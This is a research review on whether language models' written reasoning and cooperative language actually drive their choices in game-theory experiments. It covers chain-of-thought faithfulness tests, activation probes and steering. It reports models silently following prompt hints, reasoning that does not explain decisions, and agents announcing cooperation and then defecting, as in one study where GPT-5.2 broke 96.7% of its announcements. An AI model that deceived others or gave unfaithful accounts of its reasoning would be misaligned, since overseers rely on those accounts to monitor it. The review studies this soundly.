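To test whether a model's written reasoning produces its choice, researchers interfere with the reasoning. They can cut it short and ask for the answer, insert a mistake, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning from another run. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that did the first three of these to Claude models. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after twenty, the later sentences probably didn't determine the answer.

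A changed answer can also mislead, because any edit to the reasoning may disrupt the model's output. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes two safeguards. The researchers change one intermediate value and use a program to compute the answer that should follow, so a model passes only if it gives that answer. They also make a "placebo" edit that keeps the meaning, after which the answer should stay the same.

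### What tests on other tasks have found

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which the prompt contains a hint about the answer. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The review also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Models trained to reason at length may write more faithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* reports an earlier comparison in which three such models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without that training. But the comparison covered only multiple-choice exam questions with one kind of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user, so the result may not hold for games.

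Written reasoning can also help a model without being a sound argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school maths after swapping the worked solutions between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, although they never wrote a valid solution. This shows that a reader can't judge what a piece of reasoning does for a model by whether it makes sense. The models may still have done useful reasoning internally, and the experiment didn't measure faithfulness.

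None of this gives a general rate of faithfulness that would apply to a cooperation game. The most useful finding, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* takes from two earlier studies, is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. In Hi-Lo, a capable model can probably see that Hi-Hi pays most without writing anything, so a "we" in its reasoning could easily have no effect on its choice. Finding the best rule for an unreliable team requires a calculation that is much harder to do in one step, so the written reasoning is more likely to affect the choice.

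### Two edits to a model's reasoning

Suppose two players face the earlier Stag Hunt with neutral labels, A for the stag and B for the hare. The model writes "we both gain most from A". The experimenter changes this to "I gain most from A", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue.

A team reasoner chooses A because it is part of the best pair of actions, while a self-interested individual chooses A only if they think the other player is more than three quarters likely to choose it too. If the "we" put the model in the group mode, the edit should make it choose A less often. The same edit would be a weaker test in Hi-Lo, where A is an easy choice under either wording.

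However, removing the "we" from "We both gain most from A" also removes the fact that the other player gains most from A, which an individual reasoner would use to predict that player's choice. A fairer replacement is "I gain most from A, and so does the other player". The experimenter also needs a placebo edit that changes the wording but keeps the "we", such as "A is where we both gain most".

Suppose the model chooses A in 90 of 100 runs with the original sentence, 90 of 100 with the placebo, and only 60 of 100 with the fairer replacement. In that case, the "we" affected the choice. It may have led the model to reason as a team member, or it may just be a friendly word that makes the trusting option more likely.

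An experimenter can test whether the choice depends on the written calculation by changing the calculation and keeping every "we". In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with an unreliable team, a rule of defecting brings an expected total of 2. If each player has an even chance of being group-minded, the model should write that a rule of cooperating brings "us" 2.5. The experimenter changes 2.5 to 1.5, deletes everything after it and asks the model to choose. If the choice depends on the written calculation, the model should now defect.

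The experimenter should also try the reverse. If the chance is only one quarter, cooperating brings 1.875, so the team should defect. Changing that figure to 2.875 makes cooperating look better. A model that follows the altered figure in both directions is using it, but one that follows it only when it favours cooperation may already have been inclined to cooperate.

A model that sticks to its original choice may be ignoring the calculation, or it may have redone the calculation and found the error. The experimenter can look for a correction such as "wait, that should be 2.5" if the model is free to keep writing, but a model that has to answer immediately has less opportunity to make one.

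If editing the pronoun changes a model's choice and editing the calculation doesn't, the model is reacting to a word. If only editing the calculation changes the choice, the model may well be in the group mode, which doesn't require the word "we". If both edits change it, the "we" may be prompting the model to look for the best combination, while the calculation determines which one it picks.

The cooperation experiments below add or remove reasoning as a whole, or compare what a model writes with what it does, and none of them makes either edit.

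### Why poker is a useful yardstick

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) divides the path from a model's reasoning to its action into two links, one from the reasoning to the stated conclusion and one from that conclusion to the action.

Nobody can compute the correct move in a negotiation, but in Texas Hold'em poker a program can estimate a player's chance of winning by dealing out the unseen cards hundreds of times. It can then compare that chance with the price of staying in. If a player must pay 10 to stay in and the pot already holds 50, the price is 10 out of 60, or 0.167. Wang's rule is to fold if the chance of winning is below the price, raise if it is more than 0.05 above the price, and otherwise call, which means paying just enough to stay in. The rule is a rough guide, because perfect play with several players is too hard to compute.

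Wang tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, with the same model in all four seats at a table. When the prompt required a labelled line stating the decision, the models nearly always carried out that decision. The action contradicted the line in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek wrote the line in only 62% of its responses.

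When a program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked up an option the model had mentioned and then rejected. Word counts in cooperation experiments, including Yadav and colleagues' count across 8,807 private thoughts, can go wrong in the same way, because "we could share this" may come just before a reason not to.

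The link from reasoning to conclusion was weaker. Wang examined it by having Haiku write its estimated chance of winning, the price, the rule and its decision on separate lines. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

In 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11%, Haiku stated plausible figures and the correct rule but made a decision that didn't follow from them. These decisions made up a third of the errors Wang could classify. Another 38% came from poor estimates of the chance of winning, and the rest were close calls. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 3% of its decisions.

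All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications of the rule were too cautious, whereas a model that was simply bad at comparing numbers should err in both directions. In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

The written rule therefore can't fully explain these decisions. Haiku copied the rule from the prompt, but something else affected its choice, perhaps a general caution or a better sense of poker than the rule contains. A model in a cooperation game could depart from its written rule in the same way. It might write that "we" should pick the pair of actions with the highest total, add up the totals correctly, and then choose the safe option. Its conclusion would match its action, so a check that compared only those two would miss that the conclusion didn't follow from the rule.

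Even a perfect match on both links wouldn't prove that the reasoning caused the action. A model that had decided to call before writing anything could still write an argument for calling, conclude "call" and then call. Wang didn't edit the reasoning to rule this out. Researchers can also look for such an early decision in the model's activations.

### When models that reason more cooperate less

In some cooperation games, adding or removing a model's written reasoning changes its choice a great deal, so the reasoning in those games isn't only a by-product.

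Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play one round of a contribution game, 100 times in each condition. Each of four players either keeps their money or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor gets back half of what she puts in, but the group as a whole gets double. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Most of the drop appeared by five or six steps. Having the model reconsider its first decision also lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

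The added text clearly affected GPT-4o's choices, but this doesn't mean that careful thought makes a model favor itself over the group. GPT-4o had broken the problem into steps itself, and in one example the final step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that works through such a step may get its self-interested goal from the list of steps. Steps that ended with "choose what is best for all four players" might have the opposite effect.

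Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with more direct-answering models from the same companies. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 runs.

| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma: direct | Prisoner's Dilemma: reasoning | Contribution game: direct | Contribution game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
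| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The large drops in cooperation for OpenAI and Google are between models that differ in training as well as in how much they write. The comparison for Claude is cleaner because extended thinking is a feature of the same model, and its drop was small. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without long reasoning.

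Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. The agent then decided how many tokens to put into its group's pool, which grew by 60%.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar game. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

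Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is weak evidence against the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation, because the figure for the high setting comes from a single run.

### Why talk and choice can go together

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the agents to justify their decisions and used GPT-4o to classify the arguments. Agents that became more cooperative over the game were 63.4 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than agents whose cooperation collapsed. The defecting agents' justifications were 32.3 points more likely to appeal to the Nash equilibrium and 28.2 points more likely to appeal to free-riding on others' contributions.

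This is a very large difference, but the agents differed in more than their arguments. The increasingly cooperative ones were mostly GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, while the collapse was typical of o1-mini. A single difference in training could affect both how a model writes and what it contributes. For example, training on friendly conversations might make a model likely both to write "together we can achieve more" and to give. Its talk and its choices would then be correlated, even though deleting the sentence wouldn't change what it gives.

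The choice can also shape the written reasoning, since a model that has already settled on contributing will tend to argue for it. This is a particular concern for o1-mini. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of its o1 models, so GPT-4o could classify only the justification that o1-mini gave with its decision. Comparing different runs of one model would remove the differences in training, but the choice could still shape the reasoning.

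The cooperative models sometimes justify cooperating largely by their own gain. In an example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and added that this might influence the rewards it received. If all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 to the contributor, so the claim about its own payoff is false unless the rewards make up the difference.

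*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning causes cooperation or only accompanies it. Copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt showed them a set number of past rounds. Showing more rounds lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

The models used more forward-looking language where cooperation held up. With 80 rounds visible, they averaged 0.504 on a measure that compares forward-looking words with words about history and risk, against 0.340 where cooperation declined. But some models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning and cooperated at high rates, so the topics a model writes about poorly predict its choice.

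Liu and colleagues then removed the written reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time in the Trust Game when it wrote out its reasoning, and 100% of the time when it gave only its decision. In the other three games, it cooperated 100% of the time even with written reasoning. Writing out reasons can therefore reverse a model's behaviour, but whether it does depends on the game.

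Removing all the reasoning doesn't show which part of it mattered. To test the forward-looking part, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of it selected from a contribution game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. In the Trust Game, which was not in the training examples, it rose from 34.8% to 100%.

But 98% of the selected examples ended in a cooperative choice. Mistral probably hadn't just memorised the name of an option, since it also improved in other games, but it may have learned a general habit of cooperating and picked up the language along with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection doesn't eliminate this kind of problem. Training a second model on cooperative examples that lack the forward-looking language would help to separate the two explanations.

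Even if forward-looking reasoning does cause cooperation, it needn't be group deliberation. The agents were prompted to aim for long-term rewards, and an individual in a repeated game can cooperate solely because her partner may stop cooperating tomorrow if she defects today.

### Promises followed by defection

Models also use "we" in messages to other players. Unlike private reasoning, these messages can influence them, but the messages are easy to compare with what the model does next.

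*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the others and then chose. In groups made up of five copies of one model (GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6), agents chose something other than what they had announced between 0% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the model and the game.

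In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. They all do better if everyone orders the cheap meal, but each gains by ordering the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ended up ordering expensive ones, breaking 96.7% of their announcements. The Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones. The announcements would therefore have misled anyone who used them to predict which group would cooperate.

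The private plans were usually a better guide to the models' choices than the announcements were. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, the plan already contained the deviation in more than 90% of cases. But in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2's plans contained the deviation in only 4.5% of the cases where it broke its announcement. Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

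In a related experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models prewritten announcements. The models departed from these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This omission doesn't necessarily make the reasoning unfaithful, because the models hadn't made the promises themselves and the announcements may have played no part in their choices.

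Apologies show the same gap between words and actions. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy could apologise and give a reason, and both saw the messages before choosing again. After apologising for defecting while the other copy cooperated, GPT-5.5 cooperated about 96% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 99%, and Mistral Large 3 only about 48%.

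The models' stated reasons didn't explain the difference. When the agent that had defected gave "repair trust" as its reason, and the prompt also described an earlier round, both copies of Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated next in about 74% of cases. Both copies of Mistral cooperated in about 23% of cases and both defected in about 49%.

Some of these failures may come from confusion about the options. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate with OptionA", although Option A was defection, and both then defected. In a second experiment, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in which it had supposedly cooperated while its partner defected. It wrote of rebuilding trust, recommended that both players choose Option A, and then chose A every time. Its choice matched its recommendation, but the recommendation didn't fit the cooperative aim in its apology. Similarly, Haiku's poker decisions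 didn't always follow from the figures it had written down.

Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that the models decided for themselves whether to apologise, so these comparisons can't show that an apology changed the next choice. Their design would make that easy to test, because each model chooses in response to a separate prompt containing both copies' messages. An experimenter could replace a model's apology with a neutral message in that prompt and see whether the model still cooperates.

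## What happens inside a model when it chooses to cooperate?

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to test whether its choice depends on that text, but this doesn't show what the model computed before it began to write. If a model answers with a single word, there is no written reasoning to edit. In both cases, researchers can study the model's activations instead.

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each word, and each layer adds to those numbers, partly by using the lists for earlier words. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final word of the prompt into a probability for every word it could write next.

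### Reading and changing the activations

To train a probe, researchers run the model on two kinds of prompt, such as games where the partner has always cooperated and games where it has always defected, and record the activations after one layer. If the probe can then distinguish the two kinds on new prompts, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, trained such a probe on Llama-3-8B. It was right every time, at every layer. This isn't surprising, because each prompt listed 5 to 24 past rounds in which the partner had always made the same move. They couldn't train a probe to read the model's own choice, because the model favoured Defect on all 100 prompts and a classifier needs examples of both answers.

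The logit lens reads a provisional answer from the activations after each layer by applying the conversion that the model normally applies only after its last layer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as what the model would choose if it had to answer at that layer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare only the two action words. If the conversion gives Cooperate a probability of C and Defect a probability of D, their readout is C / (C + D). A readout of 0.9 could mean that the model is about to write Cooperate, or that Cooperate has a probability of 0.0009, Defect has 0.0001, and the model is about to write something else. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the lens on models that had to answer A or B. In the middle layers, the most likely word was often an ordinary word rather than A or B.

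Steering and a similar method called clamping both need a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations. Researchers can find one by taking the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompts. They then scale the result to length 1 and call it v. Any activations h contain some amount s of v.

Steering adds a fixed amount α of a direction v to the model's activation h, which gives h + αv. Clamping replaces s, the amount of v already in h, with a chosen value c, which gives h + (c − s)v. Suppose s is 4 for one prompt and −2 for another. Steering by 5 changes these amounts to 9 and 3, so the prompts still differ, while clamping to 5 makes both amounts 5. If the model's choice depends on this amount, clamping should control the choice.

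The logit lens shows only a correlation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in a review of these methods. Steering and clamping show that a change to the activations can change the choice. But a large enough push in almost any direction may disturb a model, so researchers also need to compare the effect with that of pushes in random directions.

### Cooperation that depends on two words

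Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the same payoffs as in the first example of the game. The prompt described each model as a rational agent whose goal was to maximise its own total payoff. It also named the game and identified mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium.

When the models had to answer with one word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds. The researchers then changed the prompt step by step. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

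| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without the statement about equilibrium | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Without the name of the game | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without the name, payoffs rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Circle and Square instead of Cooperate and Defect | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

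No prompt told the models to help the group, so obedience can't explain why the three larger models cooperated. Self-interest fits poorly too. A player in a long game can gain by keeping its partner cooperative, but the gain is just as large when the options are called Circle and Square, and under those labels the three models cooperated in only 36% to 52% of rounds. Team reasoning has the same problem, because a team reasoner should choose the same action under either pair of labels. Of the four rival explanations of a cooperative "we", word-triggered cooperation fits these results best.

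The three larger models responded to their partner's behavior, however, rather than simply repeating a friendly word. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired any of them with Llama-3-8B, which defects in the named game, both players soon defected in almost every round. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes an earlier experiment in which a Llama 3 model was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" may therefore trigger a policy of cooperating as long as the partner does. An individual reasoner would use the partner's record in this way, but a model could also follow the policy by copying the partner's last move.

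Llama-3-8B's defection also depends on the wording. When the game was left unnamed but the payoffs stayed the same, its cooperation rate rose from 2% to 51%, with large differences between runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defects because it recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma, not because it has worked out from the payoffs that defecting is better.

### A late swing towards cooperation

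Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to prompts in which both players had defected in every past round. In Llama-3-8B, the readout favoured Defect through layer 23, three quarters of the way through the model. The readout for Cooperate then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer.

The readout in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, also swung late, reaching 0.970 at layer 77, but ended at 0.821. In Qwen2.5-72B, the readout for Cooperate fell to 0.131 in the middle layers, rose to 0.970 at layer 77 and ended at 0.589.

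This could be a self-interested calculation, followed by a cooperative tendency that overrides it and then a partial correction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the swing a "cooperative override" that suppresses equilibrium play. If they are right, cooperation in these models is added on top of self-interest, and talk of "we" might be too.

The early preference for Defect may not come from self-interest, though. Defect was the only action either player had taken in the prompts, so the model may have favoured the word because it kept appearing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results with neutral labels make this explanation more plausible. In the Circle and Square games they examined with the lens, the final readout gave the action repeated in the record a probability of 0.85 to 0.93. The shape of the curve across the layers depended on which label the prompt listed first, not on the payoffs.

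The early layers may not contain a provisional decision. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied four older models on tasks with a fixed set of answers. A model typically ranked the permitted answers highest in the first half of its layers and chose among them later. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, one of the models favoured "positive" on average up to the last layer. That early preference is not a reason to conclude that the model first judged the text to be positive and later overrode that judgment.

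The lens can also give the wrong timing, because the middle layers may store information in a form that the final conversion doesn't decode correctly. A "tuned lens" corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) followed a small model as it produced "worst" as the opposite of "best". With the ordinary lens, the process was visible only in the last three layers, but the tuned lens showed it starting six layers earlier. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the ordinary lens, so the apparent late override may be a preference that formed earlier and only later became readable.

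However, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the ordinary and tuned lenses agreed at least 99.2% of the time on whether a model leaned towards the correct answer. So the ordinary lens isn't always misleading about a simple preference. But the questions had correct answers, and the agreement doesn't show whether an early preference is a decision or a default.

Late reversals aren't specific to strategy either. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the lens to trace how later layers suppress the correct answer when a model counts characters. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the final layers reduce the model's confidence in its leading answer when it recalls facts. A general drop in confidence like this could explain why Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B end with a weaker preference for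 Cooperate, but not, by itself, why Llama-3-8B ends below one half, on the side of Defect.

The swing toward Cooperate is present before the model is trained to be a helpful assistant. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran an earlier version of the test on the base model, Llama-3-8B without that training, and the readout for Cooperate reached about 0.99 and stayed high to the end. Assistant training seems to have added only the correction, at least in this model. They suggest that the preference for cooperation comes from the generally cooperative tone of human writing, but they haven't tested this.

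### Does the readout predict what the models do?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the final correction matches how cooperatively the models play when they reason step by step. They measure play by its "Nash distance", which is how far the players' action frequencies are from those at the nearest equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

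| Model | Final readout for Cooperate | Nash distance with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.393 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.821 | 0.00 |

Llama-3-70B had the strongest final preference for Cooperate of the three models but cooperated least after reasoning, so the match does not hold. Its distance was 0.00, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos define as mutual defection. They call this result "full cooperation" when they argue for the match, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as close to equilibrium play.

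The readout fits the one-word answers better, since both larger models cooperated fully and Llama-3-8B defected. But it also fails to track behaviour within Llama-3-8B. Across all four versions of the prompt that used the words Cooperate and Defect, the readout's final value stayed between 0.359 and 0.393, while the model's rate of cooperation ranged from 2% to 100%.

A mismatch isn't surprising, because the lens prompts asked the model to think step by step, but the researchers took the readout before it had written anything. They also left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message to a chatbot. When they let Llama-3-8B continue from some of these prompts, it wrote "Please respond with your answer", so neither Cooperate nor Defect was its most likely next word. The readout compares two words the model wasn't about to write, so it is at best indirect evidence about a choice.

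### Is there a self-interested player underneath?

If cooperation suppressed a self-interested calculation, removing the words that trigger cooperation should reveal that calculation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this with 48 randomly generated games whose options were always called Circle and Square. The models' play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B.

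Distance from equilibrium is an imperfect measure of self-interest, because players in a repeated game can have good reasons to depart from equilibrium. But some departures can't have a good reason. In one game, each player has an option that is always better for them, and if both choose it, each gets their highest payoff in the game (9 for one player and 6 for the other). Players should therefore choose this option whether they reason from self-interest or as a group. Both Qwen models chose it every time, but Llama-3-70B's distance from equilibrium was 0.68, which is what we would see if each copy chose the worse option in about a third of the rounds.

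Other failures were more extreme. When the researchers removed the randomness from Llama-3-8B's answers, two copies playing each other sometimes repeated the same pair of choices from the second round on, and one copy lost every remaining round. The losing copy finished up to 391 points behind an opponent that never changed its move. A player trying to maximise its own payoff would have tried the other option.

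Qwen2.5-72B is a partial exception. It almost never cooperated in the six random games that had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when one option was better, it often chose it. For this model, it is more plausible that the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" override a choice it would otherwise base on payoffs. Yet it cooperated in 47% of rounds when the options in the original Prisoner's Dilemma were called Circle and Square, so it doesn't reliably choose by payoffs even without those labels. None of the four models seems to be a competent individual reasoner whose self-interest is merely hidden.

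The same games give little sign of group reasoning. In one dilemma, the players get 5 and 6 if both defect and 6 and 7 if both cooperate, so cooperation raises their total from 11 to 13. In another, cooperation raises the total from 6 to 14. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 95% of rounds in the first game but only 1% in the second, where the group had far more to gain. The lens didn't find the late swing in the first game, so a model can cooperate almost all the time without it.

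A few of the random games resemble Hi-Lo or the Stag Hunt and could have been more revealing. In one game, both players get 9 at one equilibrium, and they get 4 and 2 at another. Both Qwen models had a distance of 0.00 in this game, but the distance is zero at either equilibrium, and the published results don't include which one the models reached. Knowing this would show whether they select the better joint outcome under neutral labels, although an individual who treats the partner's choice as a coin flip would also select it.

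### A "cooperation" direction that favours Hare

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for a direction that controls the choice in Llama-3-8B. They took the average difference between two sets of activations at layer 22 and used it for steering and clamping. Without intervention, the readout for Cooperate was 0.393. Steering by −5 reduced it to 0.005, and steering by +15 raised it to 0.974, although the model's text had already visibly deteriorated at +10.

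Clamping gave a cleaner result. The researchers changed the activations only at layer 22 and the last word of the prompt. Across twenty values from −30 to +30, the readout rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent. At +30, the model continued one prompt with "Please make a decision, and we", but a single continuation isn't enough evidence that the direction has anything to do with thinking as a group.

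The Stag Hunt is a better test of what the direction means, because cooperating there gives both players a better result. As in the earlier example, each player gets 4 if both choose Stag and 3 if both choose Hare. If the direction meant "do what is best for us", steering along it should move the model towards Stag. Instead, the more the researchers steered towards "cooperation", the less the model favoured Stag (a correlation of −0.82).

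Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reasonably infer that the direction isn't tied to the word "Defect", since it also has an effect in a game without that word. But it isn't a general direction for cooperation either. It might, for instance, push the model away from whichever action the record keeps repeating. That action was Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts, and if it was Stag in the Stag Hunt prompts, the same tendency would explain both shifts. Prompts with mixed records could test this.

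The direction also didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts. The three new directions were nearly identical to one another but unrelated to the original. As a further control, the researchers tried three random directions. The table shows the readout for Cooperate when they clamped each direction to the two ends of the range.

| Direction | Clamped to −30 | Clamped to +30 |
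|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New extraction A | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| New extraction B | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New extraction C | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 1 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 2 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random 3 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Clamping the new directions to −30 almost eliminated the preference for Cooperate, though Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe them as nearly inert under clamping and conclude that the original direction is special. But none of the new directions could raise the readout much above its normal value of 0.393, so they don't control the choice both ways as the original does.

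The random directions are a bigger problem for the claim that the original is special. Two of the three moved the readout across most of its range, from 0.786 to 0.111 and from 0.858 to 0.038. Both moved it the opposite way from the original, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the researchers could have reversed either one and obtained a "cooperation" direction by chance. The original still covers a wider range, and its effect is smooth. The published results give only the two ends of the clamping range for the random directions, so they don't show whether those directions have an equally smooth effect.

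The pushes may have been very large. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and found an average length of about 35 at layer 19. If Llama-3-8B is similar, clamping a direction to 30 adds a vector almost as long as the activations. In their experiments on a Qwen model, large random pushes reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third. A random push of this size shows how much of an effect needs no special direction, although it isn't a neutral comparison.

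### Steering a model to be generous

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) started from a character trait rather than a game. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity or helping a colleague. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each one under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs that differed clearly. They took the average difference in Qwen's activations between the encouraged and discouraged answers as an "altruism" direction, and added it at layer 20 while the model played six games.

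In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering also changed its explanations. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when the researchers steered the model away from altruism. When they steered it towards altruism, "utility" almost never appeared, and "kind" appeared about once per answer.

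This is evidence that steering can affect choices as well as wording, and that generous words and generous choices can have a common cause. But it isn't evidence of group reasoning. The two players have $100 between them whatever the model gives, so a team reasoner who adds up payoffs has no reason to give $55 instead of $15. Steering seems to have changed what the model cares about, or at least how it behaves towards others, and someone can care about others while still reasoning as an individual.

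Steering also changed the model's words more than its choices. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As Sun and Zhang increased the steering, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings of the model's text tripled, while the payments rose by only half. Part of this gap may come from the strongest steering, which also made the text less coherent and sometimes produced reasons that didn't match the model's decision.

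In several games, steering the model more strongly along a "forgiveness" direction made it sound more forgiving but choose less forgivingly. In the Trust Game, for example, the model decides how much money to send to a partner who has let it down before, and the partner receives three times that amount. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner and talk about what both could gain. With strong steering, it talked about "rebuilding confidence" but recommended cautious amounts of around $30. The two players' total is highest if the model sends everything, so the cautious choice was worse for the pair.

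Judging these models by their explanations would have led to the wrong conclusion about their choices. The ratings also have a weakness, because GPT-4.1-mini both helped select the examples for the directions and judged the results. The amounts of money depend less on its judgment, although it also extracted those from the answers.

Sun and Zhang then constructed directions for the model's predictions about others. They asked it, for example, how much the other player would give. Steering along the "expected altruism" direction changed these predictions more than steering along the direction for the model's own altruism did. The two directions partly overlap.

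In the Stag Hunt, a benefactor who reasons as an individual needs both a concern for the total payoff and a forecast of what the partner will do. Sun and Zhang's results suggest that researchers could change one without changing the other as much, but they don't show how the model combines the two. The study covered one small model in one-off games, and none of its directions represents group reasoning, in which a player finds the best combination of actions and does its part in it.

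### When the label doesn't name the effect

Researchers can also use a program to find the directions first and label them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. Each feature has its own direction. People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts in which it is most active.

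In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used 65,536 such features to study Llama-3.3-70B in the Ultimatum Game. Another player has 100 tokens and offers the model some of them. If the model accepts, the players split the tokens as proposed, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. One of the most active features was labeled "Game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition".

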